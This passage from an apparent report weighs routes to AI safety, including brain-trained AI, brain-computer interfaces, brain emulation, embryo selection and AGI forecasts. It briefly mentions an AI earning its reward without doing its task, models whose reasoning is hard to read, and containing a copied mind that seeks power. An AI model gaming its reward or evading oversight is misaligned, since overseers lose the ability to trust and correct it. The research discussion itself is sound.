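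Another proposal is to copy what the brain rewards. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whose ideas appear in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, divides the brain into a large learning subsystem, which models the world and makes plans, and a steering subsystem, which supplies the basic drives. If the drives behind kindness and shame are fairly simple, engineers could give an AI similar ones without mapping the whole brain.

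*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) suggests testing related ideas in simulated worms, flies and fish. For instance, addiction resembles what happens when an AI earns its reward without doing its task, so researchers could compare how easily different animals become addicted. These small simulations would cost far less than a human emulation. But human drives don't reliably produce good people. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, and nobody knows what the same drives would do in a mind much more capable than ours.

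### What implants can do now

A brain-computer interface (BCI) could help people directly. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiasts' account based on the company's own publications, gives these results from its first two years:

| Measure | Neuralink's reported result |
|---|---|
| Participants | 21 by January 2026, in trials open in four countries |
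| Cursor control | Several people at 8–10 bits a second, the average range for a healthy person with a mouse |
| Typing | Up to 40 words a minute, by imagining finger movements |
| Serious harm from the device | None |
| Latest large funding round | $650 million, in June 2025 |

By November 2026, Neuralink had more than 30 participants and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application for approval. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device is still experimental.

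Other companies use different hardware. Synchron places 16 electrodes inside a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but picks up much less detail. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026 to work on ultrasound and engineered molecules instead of electrodes.

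All these medical devices restore a lost function, which is much easier than raising intelligence. A paralysed person still forms the intention to move her hand, and the implant only has to carry it past the injury. Engineers also know the right output, because they ask her to aim at a target on the screen. They record her neurons and adjust the decoder until the cursor goes there. Much of the progress has come from better software. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) credits machine learning, rather than a better electrode array, for the 2016 experiment in which a paralysed monkey walked again.

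No equivalent target exists for better thinking. To improve a researcher's judgement, an engineer would have to know which brain activity produces better judgement and how to bring that activity about, and a decoder that only reads her brain can't produce it. Companies also have commercial reasons to start with disease. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the brain-chip company INBRAIN, told Newsday that such devices might one day augment intelligence but she would concentrate on disease first.

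### Is bandwidth the limit?

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued that people fall behind computers because they send and receive information too slowly. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech tested this idea in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in roughly a billion.

Typing shows how such a low figure is calculated. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of new information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Finger speed isn't the only limit, because the rate is also low for memorising cards, which involves no typing. The order of a shuffled pack contains about 226 bits, and the fastest memorisers take in a pack in about 13 seconds, or about 17 bits a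 second.

Neuralink's similar figures come from a different measure, a cursor test that counts how many targets a person can select and how fast. On a screen with 1,000 possible targets, each correct choice counts as about 10 bits (log₂(1,000) ≈ 10). By Zheng and Meister's method, participants' typing speed of 40 words a minute comes to only about 3 bits a second.

On either measure, the implant restores a paralysed person to nearly ordinary speed. A healthy researcher who already types quickly would gain little from it. If she forms her thoughts about as fast as she can express them, a faster connection would be idle most of the time.

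The best reply is that the most powerful uses of a BCI would bypass behaviour. The two halves of a brain exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibres without turning them into sentences. A link between two people's brains might let one use the other's half-formed ideas in a similar way, and an artificial memory might bring up a relevant fact before its owner thought to look for it. Zheng and Meister's estimate doesn't rule this out, because it measures what people do, not the signals between parts of a brain.

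A reader commenting on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* guessed that the interesting uses of brain interfaces need very many precise connections, perhaps more than a million. Going from about 1,000 electrodes to a million takes about ten doublings, or 30 years if engineers doubled the number every three years. The electrodes would also have to send signals into the brain without damaging it, and adults would need to learn to use them. Even then, two linked brains might still attend to one thing at a time, and so make decisions no faster than before.

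Shulman (2023) argues in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* that even a successful BCI would keep people level with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would go on improving while brains stayed much the same. BCIs would therefore have to help earlier, by leading people to better decisions about the first AGI systems. He also doubts that letting an advanced AI read and write to human brains is a sensible way to align it. The company AE Studio once planned to use its consulting profits to develop BCIs that would help people solve problems such as alignment, but it switched to working on alignment directly because it came to expect powerful AI sooner.

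### Low-fidelity copies of a person

Researchers could also try to copy a person without mapping her brain. *Lo-fi approaches for uploading* (Mitelut) proposes training models on detailed records of behaviour and neural recordings, as a nearer-term goal than recording every neuron. Gwern Branwen (2023), in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, would train a separate network for each part of the brain and join them, though he admits to "furiously handwaving" about how to train the whole. Like a distilled emulation, the result could need little compute to run.

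Neurotechnology short of emulation competes mainly with language models that imitate a person from what she says and writes. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers did when they retook it two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, the model gets about 68% right. That is impressive for a two-hour interview, but a survey doesn't show how she would act under pressure or after a year in a new job.

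Brain recordings might show that a person hesitated, found an argument repellent before accepting it, or gave two identical answers for different reasons, even if she never said so. The teacher-and-student experiment is somewhat encouraging, because students that matched the teacher's internal activity were more robust to attacks than students that copied only its answers. The main obstacle is noise, which removed this advantage in the experiment. A thousand electrodes record only a tiny sample of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and a scanner blurs together the activity of many neurons.

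Behaviour alone can't specify a brain. At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person produces about 26 megabytes of behaviour a year, or 1.3 gigabytes in 50 years. A brain has about 170 trillion connections, so even a perfect record of that behaviour would be consistent with many different brains. Most of the differences between them might never matter, but the ones that did would tend to show up in situations unlike any in the record.

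Neither kind of copy would keep the person's learning rules, or any memory that left no trace in the data. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, calls such a model a "digital descendant" and distinguishes it from an emulation. The term is a good one, because a descendant may share many of a person's opinions without having earned the trust that friends place in that person.

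In the comments on *Shouldn't we just superimitate low-res uploads?*, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea says he is particularly interested in using such copies for alignment research, while another reader replies that uploading is more clearly valuable when the copies are exact. A rough copy could be useful for producing ideas that others can check. But it would compete with AI agents that already cost a few dollars an hour, and it would have to produce ideas they don't.

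### What a convincing result would look like

Studies of brain-trained AI often measure whether a model has become more like a brain. A safety case needs evidence that it behaves better, and that the brain data was the reason. One way to get it would be to extend the tests that Chen and colleagues used on automated alignment researchers:

1. Scan a group of people while they judge cases of lying, flattery and manipulation, and also record their spoken answers.
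2. Train one copy of a small language model on the answers and scans, another on the answers alone, and a third on the answers with the scans shuffled so that they no longer match.
3. Compare all three with the best existing method on safety tests that nobody used in training, and check that none has lost general ability.
4. Repeat any success on a much larger model, then continue training it on other tasks to see whether the improvement lasts.

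The shuffled scans are needed because almost any additional training signal can change a model a little. Assuming scanner time costs $600 an hour, scanning 100 people for ten hours each would cost $600,000, and training the small models would add little to that. The same money would buy 4,000 hours of expert judgement at $150 an hour, so the scans would have to improve the model more than that judgement would to justify their cost. Repeating the test inside an AI company's full training process would cost far more and require the company's cooperation.

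Testing a low-fidelity copy of a person requires a similar comparison. Researchers could build one model from a two-hour interview and another from the same interview plus brain recordings, then see which better predicts the person's decisions in unfamiliar situations months later. If the recordings don't improve the predictions, the interview alone is better value.

BCIs for healthy people are harder to test, because volunteers would need brain surgery with no medical benefit. A company could first test whether any of the people who already have implants for paralysis can do a demanding mental task better than healthy people with a keyboard and an AI assistant. This would cost little beyond the existing trials. Building a device with a million connections would cost much more, given that Neuralink raised $650 million in one round for a device with about a thousand.

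Before anyone commits sums like that, somebody needs to estimate which neurotechnologies would help AI safety and what each would cost. Cvitkovic thought this initial research would cost less than $100,000. At the 2023 workshop, participants could choose to rank the proposals by timeline, feasibility, impact or cost. Nobody chose cost, so the organisers quickly filled in that ranking themselves.

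## Which routes could make the danger worse on the way?

Every route produces intermediate results before it achieves what its supporters want, and some of these could add to the danger. Emulation research would first produce models of parts of the brain, which AI developers could use long before anyone had a trustworthy emulation of a person. Alignment research has already helped companies build more capable AI. People with enhanced intelligence might do the same, or have dangerous aims of their own. At present spending, emulation research probably does little harm of this kind. But a large project that came close to working could produce knowledge that does a great deal of harm and that nobody could take back.

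### The trouble with getting halfway

The case against emulation research accepts that a finished emulation would be valuable. It has four steps:

1. A faithful emulation of a decent person would be a general intelligence with human values, and it could help people escape the danger from AI.
2. Researchers would make partial brain emulations first. These need not talk or think, so even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.
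3. AI developers could use the partial emulations, or the methods for making them. They have more money than emulation researchers and more practice at turning ideas into working systems.
4. Most projects would stop partway, because a complete emulation is so much harder than a partial one.

A typical project would therefore speed up AI without delivering the emulation that was supposed to make it safer.

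The second step has good support. Researchers can reach the surface of the brain more easily than its depths, and can measure changes over milliseconds more easily than changes over days. Some kinds of cell are also much rarer than others. Knowledge is therefore likely to arrive in pieces, as it has in neuroscience so far, though a scanning method could conceivably give no data until it was nearly finished and then everything at once.

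A team that tried to avoid the problem by working in secret would have to keep a large group of specialists quiet for many years, and just learning that a method worked would help outsiders.

An emulation team might try to copy a brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in their roadmap that this was possible. If they were right, the team might learn little that AI developers could reuse. But simulating every detail is extremely slow. Even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time with a program that simulated each transistor in an old games machine. Engineers get useful speed by working out what the circuit computes and leaving out the rest, and an emulation team would probably have to do the same. Whether or not it did, its tools for copying a whole cortex could also be used to copy a small piece.

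Leaving out the slow learning rules would protect the most useful secrets, but the resulting model would behave like a person for only a minute or so, making it about as useful as existing language models.

Machine learning is another shortcut. If a team can't measure how neurons learn, it can train a network to fill the gap until the whole model performs well. But few of the ways a model can perform well are human. It might match the original person for 30 seconds and then drift, because it learns by an artificial rule instead of the brain's own, which nobody had measured. Filling gaps this way makes the model more capable but weakens the case for trusting it. AI developers also learn from it how to turn a partial emulation into a working system.

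### Two transitions and the risk of a detour

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument that people will face two dangerous transitions if emulation comes before AI built from scratch, instead of only one if that AI comes first. On this argument, AI built from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation because it doesn't have to keep the brain's design, so people must face its arrival at some point even if they develop emulation first.

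Eth still prefers to have emulation first, because he thinks that fast copies of able and ethical people would make the later transition much safer. Some invented numbers show what his argument needs. Suppose that AI without emulation carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 10% risk, and if that goes well, emulated researchers cut the risk from AI to 20%. The total is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

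Emulation comes out slightly ahead. Eth cites an estimate that emulations might run a thousand times faster than people. Under the hardware estimates given earlier, they would run about five times faster, so the cut from 30% to 20% would be hard to achieve through speed alone.

Work on emulation could also lead to neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI, which Bostrom and Eth both consider the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than AI built from scratch, and so harder to align, and it would lack the compassion that a copied person might have. Eth draws a J-shaped curve in which safety falls as AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply for a nearly complete copy.

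Suppose the risk from neuromorphic AI is 50%, and that a push for emulation has a probability p of producing it instead. The total risk is

0.28 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p

This passes 30% when p is about 9%. With these numbers, even if the objection about two transitions fails, emulation could still be a bad bet because of a one-in-ten chance that neuromorphic AI arrives first. Eth accepts this point and supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

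Eth proposes developing nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record chemical and electrical activity inside a living brain. He thinks emulation needs them because so much happens inside cells, whereas neuromorphic AI might manage with general principles. Probes would help neuromorphic AI too, but Eth expects it to arrive close in time to emulation and further from AI built from scratch. A five-year speed-up could therefore put emulation ahead of neuromorphic AI if it was three years behind, but would not put neuromorphic AI ahead of AI built from scratch if that gap was fifteen years.

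This is clever, but it depends on knowing the gaps between three technologies that don't exist. Probes that could record learning in every cell would also give AI developers the data that critics of emulation most want to keep from them.

### Is a wiring map safer than a theory of learning?

Some brain research may help alignment more than it helps AI developers. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) hopes researchers will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner, but is enthusiastic about mapping the brain's connections.

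He reasons that the two kinds of work expose different things. He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, so a small sample shows most of what a map could, and thousands of small studies have already examined such samples. The brain's innate drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere, each with its own job. By his estimate, specialist laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map of the whole brain would help the laboratories choose which groups to study first.

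Someone trying to give an AI decent motives might need to know how loneliness or compassion works, but developers can build a powerful system without knowing this. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, pointing out that existing maps of pieces of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

The argument is plausible but depends on researchers finding few more surprises in the cortex. Human cortex may differ from mouse cortex, which researchers have mapped in most detail. People looking for the learning algorithm could also use cheaper mapping. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, employs neuroscientists to find what one of them called the brain's "core algorithm".

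Even so, the two sides partly agree. The case against emulation research includes two concessions: wiring maps might do more good than harm, and a crash programme could be acceptable if somebody else has already discovered the brain's learning algorithms, since there would then be little left to leak. Byrnes, on the other side, agrees that an organisation trying to build a true human emulation would probably do harm.

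People still disagree about how much faster AI progress they should accept in return for knowledge about alignment. Byrnes would accept a small speedup. His critics distrust such trade-offs because people in AI safety have made them before and ended up mostly speeding up AI, and funders did not foresee this.

### How could the cost be only one day?

The 2026 memo on emulation's costs, discussed earlier, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It multiplies two fractions:

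days gained per year = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (the grant's share of relevant neuroscience)

The central values are 3% and 7%, which give about 0.8 days for each year of AI progress, with a full range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in AI. Only two, neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images, clearly depended on neuroscience, and the later one dates from 1989. The memo also considers a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience produces a sudden breakthrough that speeds up AI by five years. That would save an average of one year per decade, and the high estimate of four days is based on this figure.

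Critics of emulation can accept nearly all of this. They also think that ordinary neuroscience has given AI little, but only because it hasn't yet got very far, and they warn about a project that gets much further. Suppose a team is one step away from working out how human neurons learn, and the discovery would bring AGI forward by five years. If a $100 million grant raises the team's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it brings AGI forward by six months on average.

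The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200 because one is for average neuroscience and the other is for a project close to success. Most emulation money today pays for data on flies, fish and mice, so the memo's figure is the better guide to a typical grant. But a funder has to use the same assumptions to estimate benefits and harms, so anyone who expects a grant to be decisive for emulation can't also count its harm at one day.

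The harm also depends on how much AI developers still have to learn from brains. If their present methods will produce AGI in three years, discoveries about neurons can't bring it forward by more than three years.

### Alignment research has the same problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. It also turned models that only continued text into assistants that people would pay for. The automated alignment researchers described earlier could have a similar effect. If a company replaces their safety score with a score for general ability, the same agents will work to make AI more capable.

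The newer designs could also make the danger worse. Guaranteed safe AI requires training AI to write formal proofs, which probably also makes it better at mathematics and programming. Scientist AI needs a very capable predictor, which someone could turn into an agent by writing a short program.

If developers would need a discovery to build AGI, somebody is likely to make it before AGI arrives, so publishing it early mainly brings AGI closer. Better ways of searching for a plan are an example. Work that isn't needed to build AGI may never happen unless safety researchers do it. Byrnes puts the choice of what an AI should be rewarded for in this second category, since a developer can build a powerful AI without choosing well.

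Sceptics reply that such work may be safe only because it avoids the hard part. To know whether an AI's goals will survive as it learns and changes itself, researchers may have to understand how intelligence works, and that knowledge would help anyone build it. Even very abstract research can raise this worry. One co-author of *Logical Induction*, a paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, now thinks it probably shouldn't have been published.

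Refusing to publish anything that might help AI developers would rule out most alignment research. That seems excessive when companies are making rapid progress without that research. The case for caution is stronger for discoveries about how learning or reasoning works in general, especially when the benefit to safety is speculative.

### Would more able people just build AI sooner?

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen also collects the arguments against amplifying intelligence. He doesn't believe many of them as he lists them, but some make him hesitate.

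He divides AI research into "Red" work, which takes proven ideas and scales them up with huge training runs, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas. Governments can find and regulate Red work because it needs data centres, money and power, but Blue work may need only a few clever people with ordinary computers. Extra intelligence would probably speed up Blue work more, since it lacks hard ideas. In the long run, Blue work brings AGI closer. Red work would also benefit, because its companies can offer very able people the highest salaries.

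Alignment research might gain less from human intelligence enhancement because it has fewer experiments that give clear answers, and a new idea often rules out an approach without suggesting another. Newcomers have to understand many known obstacles before they can contribute, so extra people tend to repeat one another's work. Progress also depends on patience and willingness to find faults in one's own reasoning, which IQ tests don't measure. Regulation might gain least, because it requires explaining the danger, persuading politicians and negotiating agreements, and most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults.

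Speeding up AI and alignment research equally would not be enough. Suppose AGI is 15 years away and a solution to alignment is 20 years away. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both, AGI would take 7.5 years and alignment 10. AGI would still come first, and there would be half as much time to find a political solution. For alignment to come first, its speed-up factor would have to be more than a third larger than AGI's.

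One reader pointed out in the comments that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. He took this as a sign that good strategic judgement has little to do with intelligence. This fairly challenges the idea that smarter people would see the danger and act on it. But most of those people don't work on AGI either, so his observation doesn't show whether having more of them would help AI safety or AGI development more.

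In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen says he thinks enhancement would lower the risk but isn't sure. He also notes that AI development can use many fairly clever people, while alignment may benefit mainly from a few extraordinary ones, a distinction that deserves more attention than he gives it. The embryo selection on sale today adds a few IQ points at most, so the improvement it produces would suit AI companies better than alignment research. The effect will be tiny for decades, but it means that weak reprogenetics wouldn't just bring a smaller amount of the benefits he hopes for from the strong version.

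### Could the enhanced people be dangerous themselves?

Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, imagines spending as much on reprogenetics as companies now spend on data centres. At $100,000 a child, $1 trillion a year would produce 10 million greatly enhanced people, roughly the number of babies born in China annually. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so it would matter whether they cared about everyone else.

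Millidge argues that this would be harder to ensure with people than with AI. Developers can pause a model, restore an earlier version or retrain it, but nobody can do that with a person. Once developers have aligned one model, they can copy it, whereas every enhanced child would be different. An experiment on how genes affect character would take about 20 years. If 10% of the children grew up to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take power, he thinks the only options would be terrible, such as imprisoning them for life or trying to brainwash them.

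Some of his comparisons favour AI too much. He relies partly on developers being able to read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI found harder to do with Astra than with its predecessor. Copying a model also has a drawback, because any flaw that testers miss will be present in every copy.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a direct reply to his essay, argues that enhancement would spread over decades, slowly enough for a government working at human speed to pass laws in response. Brain size and the limited number of helpful variants in the human population would slow it further. No single company would control the enhanced people, who would grow up in different families and countries. One reader adds that if 1% of the enhanced people were psychopaths, the rest could deal with them, as people do now.

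*Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that enhanced people would not pose a major alignment problem because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. This is convincing for children near the natural human range, but weaker for children produced by ten standard deviations of selection, since nobody knows what else such a large change would do.

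The reply to Millidge also rests partly on the view that if enhanced people killed everyone else, the result would be very bad but still a human future, and that this matters a good deal. Many people won't share that value, and someone who mainly wants the people alive now and their descendants to survive should give the point little weight.

Millidge is right that there are far fewer ways to correct a person than a model. But his scenario needs artificial wombs and a practically unlimited supply of eggs, and he puts it at least 40 to 50 years away. A programme of a thousand children would be a much smaller risk. If 1% turned out to be dangerous, that would be ten people, living among others of similar ability.

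### Which harms could people undo?

The table compares the main harms. Its judgements about containment assume that someone notices the problem.

| Route | Possible harm on the way | Can people undo it? | Who could contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial brain emulation | AI developers learn how brains learn | No, once the knowledge spreads | The research team and its funders, before release |
| Full emulation | A copied person changes or seeks power | Probably, if operators control every copy | Whoever runs the hardware |
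| Alignment research and safer AI designs | Companies build more capable AI | They can withdraw a model, but not a published idea | AI companies, and governments through data centres |
| Reprogenetics | More AI researchers, or people with dangerous aims | Not for those already born, but later births can change | Parents, clinics, legislators and other citizens |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Better data on how brains learn | Surgeons can remove a device, but the data may spread | Device companies and medical regulators |

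Eth expects people to be able to "pull the brakes" on a dangerous emulation, because the brain's design would limit how fast the emulation could improve itself. The first emulations would also need about 20,000 GPUs each, which would be hard to hide or steal. A finished emulation might therefore be easier to contain than the knowledge that went into it.

The first children born through reprogenetics would take about 20 years to have much influence, so this route is very slow to help but gives the longest warning. In that time, parents, teachers and governments could see how the children turned out, and clinics could stop or change what they were doing.

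Discoveries about how the brain learns would give far less warning. They would help Blue research most, and a small group with ordinary computers might be able to use them without regulators noticing. A team studying the brain's learning rules would therefore need to decide what to keep private before it has results, while its funders can still require this.

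## How do AGI dates and a possible pause change the ranking?

Only alignment research, some safer AI designs and better tools for today's researchers could be ready if AGI arrives within five years. Strong reprogenetics and whole brain emulation need at least 20 years, so they can help only if AGI comes late or people delay it. Forecasts of AGI's arrival made in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because forecasters disagree about what counts as AGI.

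### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

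Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has a question about the first general AI system. To count, the system must do well on academic and programming tests, pass a long conversation test, and assemble a model car with a robot. Its question on "weakly general AI" has easier criteria and doesn't require a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed experts and proven forecasters in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asking when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

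| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 |
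| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (top forecasters) |

The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward mainly because of a METR report that the other forecasters had not seen. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. This gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7, the figure Lifland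 and colleagues use.

The estimate is uncertain. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, and the public version of the report omits the evidence against some other explanations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. He found that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than short-timeline forecasts imply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds the METR report believable but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

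The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly, and could change back. Its figures show that in August, its forecaster Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance that AI would still be unable to replace a company's programmers by 2035. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues thought that AI would probably replace the company's researchers as well in 2027.

Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that AGI will come within 15 years. In his *FAQ*, he argues that today's AI gets most of its ability by copying skills that people have already written down, and that it still needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. He also expects AI to speed up coding much more than the research that AGI still needs. METR's report weakens this last point, because METR measured the progress of the models and not just how fast programmers worked. But the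 tests behind its estimate mostly have clear goals and checkable answers, so they are weak evidence of whether AI can come up with new concepts.

### When each route could matter

A route can produce its first result long before it affects AI development. Parents can already buy embryo selection, but the first children selected this way will not be old enough to do research until the 2040s. Automated alignment research has a much shorter delay, since a company can use a better training method in its next model within months.

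The table uses the dates from earlier sections. Its last three columns are judgements about whether each route could help before AGI arrives, assuming no pause and no sudden help from AI.

| Route | First result | Could affect AI development | AGI by 2031 | AGI by 2041 | AGI after 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current alignment methods, including automated research | Already | Now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
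| Tools and training for adults | Already | Now | A little | A little | A little |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Verified software, already | About 2028 for secure software, no date for general AI | A little | Possibly | Probably |
| Scientist AI | Small test models, 2027–28 | No date announced | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Brain data for training AI | Already, in small image networks | 2032–2042 | No | Possibly | Yes |
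| Adult gene editing | None | Probably decades | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Brain-computer interfaces for healthy people | None | 2050s, for a million electrodes | No | No | Possibly |
| Embryo selection | On sale since about 2023 | 2040s | No | No | A little |
| Strong reprogenetics | First births, 2032 at the earliest | 2047–2057 | No | No | Probably |
| Whole brain emulation | A mouse, in the 2030s | Late 2040s to 2100 | No | No | Possibly |

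If AGI arrives by 2031, the options are mostly ways of making existing kinds of AI safer. Scientist AI could contribute if its guardrail works on models that companies already have, but a model trained from scratch at full scale would probably come too late. Even a perfect method for making gifted children would contribute nothing, because none of them would have been born yet.

Ten more years would give the designers of safer AI time to test their ideas on large systems, and would let neuroscientists find out whether brain data improves an AI's behaviour. Ten years would be too short for reprogenetics, because the first children from ordinary embryo selection would be about 17 in 2041, and any born through strong reprogenetics would be nine at most. Benson-Tilsen himself says that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

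If AGI is more than 40 years away, starting early matters much less and the size of the eventual benefit matters much more. Researchers would also have time to be careful. A reprogenetics programme with its first births in 2032 could wait 15 years to see how those children turned out before trying for a larger gain, and the second group of children would still reach 20 by about 2067. Emulation researchers could emulate a mouse and learn from their mistakes before they scanned a person.

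Nobody knows which case is right, so a plan should not depend entirely on one of them. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it relies on having time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer.

### What is ten years worth?

Benson-Tilsen has a calculation to show that slow routes are worth speeding up even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, provided that it has not arrived already. The chance that the world is still without AGI is 0.95^40, or 12.9%, after 40 years and 0.95^50, or 7.7%, after 50. If researchers find a way to make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, they gain the cases in which AGI would have arrived between those years:

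gain = 0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.052

That is a reduction of about 5 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. If the chance of AGI is 10% each year, AGI arrives within seven years in half of all cases, and the same work reduces the risk by only about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen considers even that very valuable.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that someone can bring the solution forward by a decade and that the solution works. A single grant is more likely to save a year at best, and strong reprogenetics might never work, or might produce brilliant people who still can't solve alignment. The table reworks the calculation with a saving of one year and an invented 20% chance of success. The last row shows another route with the same chance of success that would be ready in six years.

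| Change | Gain at 5% a year | Gain at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in year 40 instead of 50, certain to work | 5.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Ready in year 49 instead of 50, certain to work | 0.40 points | 0.06 points |
| Ready in year 49 instead of 50, 20% chance of working | 0.08 points | 0.01 points |
| Ready in year 5 instead of 6, 20% chance of working | 0.77 points | 1.18 points |

If the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, the more modest assumptions reduce the gain from 5.2 points to 0.08, about one-sixtieth as much. Saving a year on the quick route is then worth about ten times as much as saving a year on the slow one, and about a hundred times as much if the yearly chance is 10%. A slow route could still be the better investment, but only if it were much more likely to work or much easier to speed up. Benson-Tilsen would say it is both, because he thinks alignment is so hard that a quick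 solution has almost no chance, and that far fewer people work on human intelligence amplification than on alignment, so each one can do more.

The calculation also assumes that AGI without the solution always ends in catastrophe. If catastrophe followed only 30% of the time, every figure in the table would fall to 30% of its value. The 0.08 points would become about 0.02, which is still a lot when the catastrophe would kill billions of people.

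A constant yearly chance is probably the least realistic assumption, and changing it can help either side. Suppose there is a 75% chance that present methods lead to AGI within 15 years. If they don't, AI researchers need a new idea, and the yearly chance falls to 2%. A certain solution in year 40 instead of 50 would then gain

0.25 × (0.98^25 − 0.98^35) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points, more than half the original gain, even though AGI within 15 years is much more likely than in the first version (75% compared with 54%). The case for slow routes therefore depends less on the average forecast than on what people expect if the present boom ends without AGI. If they expect progress to stay slow for decades after that, long projects are worth more than the short forecasts suggest.

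One reader of *New cause area* found the argument partly convincing but thought amplification should be a secondary strategy, funded as a hedge. That seems fair, since the numbers support funding some slow work but not making it the top priority.

### Why a pause needs another route to succeed

A pause would change these numbers more than almost any grant could. Suppose strong reprogenetics starts to help in 2052 and the chance of AGI is 5% a year from 2027. The chance that AGI has not arrived by 2052 is then 0.95^25, or 28%. If governments stop AI development for 20 of those 25 years, only five years carry that risk, and the chance of no AGI by 2052 rises to 0.95^5, or 77%. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, the same pause raises the chance of no AGI by 2052 from 7% to 59%.

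These figures assume a pause that lasts the full 20 years, and one that collapsed early would lose much of the benefit. They also assume that AI is no more dangerous when development resumes than when it stopped. If companies spent the pause building faster chips and devising better algorithms, AGI might follow within a year or two of its end, and the pause would have delayed AGI by less than 20 years.

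Benson-Tilsen points out that if there is only one long-term route to safety, finishing it a year sooner helps as much as extending the pause by a year, because either removes one year in which AGI could arrive first. But a longer pause helps every slow route, while faster work on stem cells helps only reprogenetics.

A pause alone does not make anyone safer in the long run, because dangerous AI is still possible when it ends. He therefore asks what people would do with the time. Some research would continue anyway, but a child born in the tenth year of a 20-year pause would be only ten when it ended. The slow routes benefit most from a pause if people start them before it or at its beginning.

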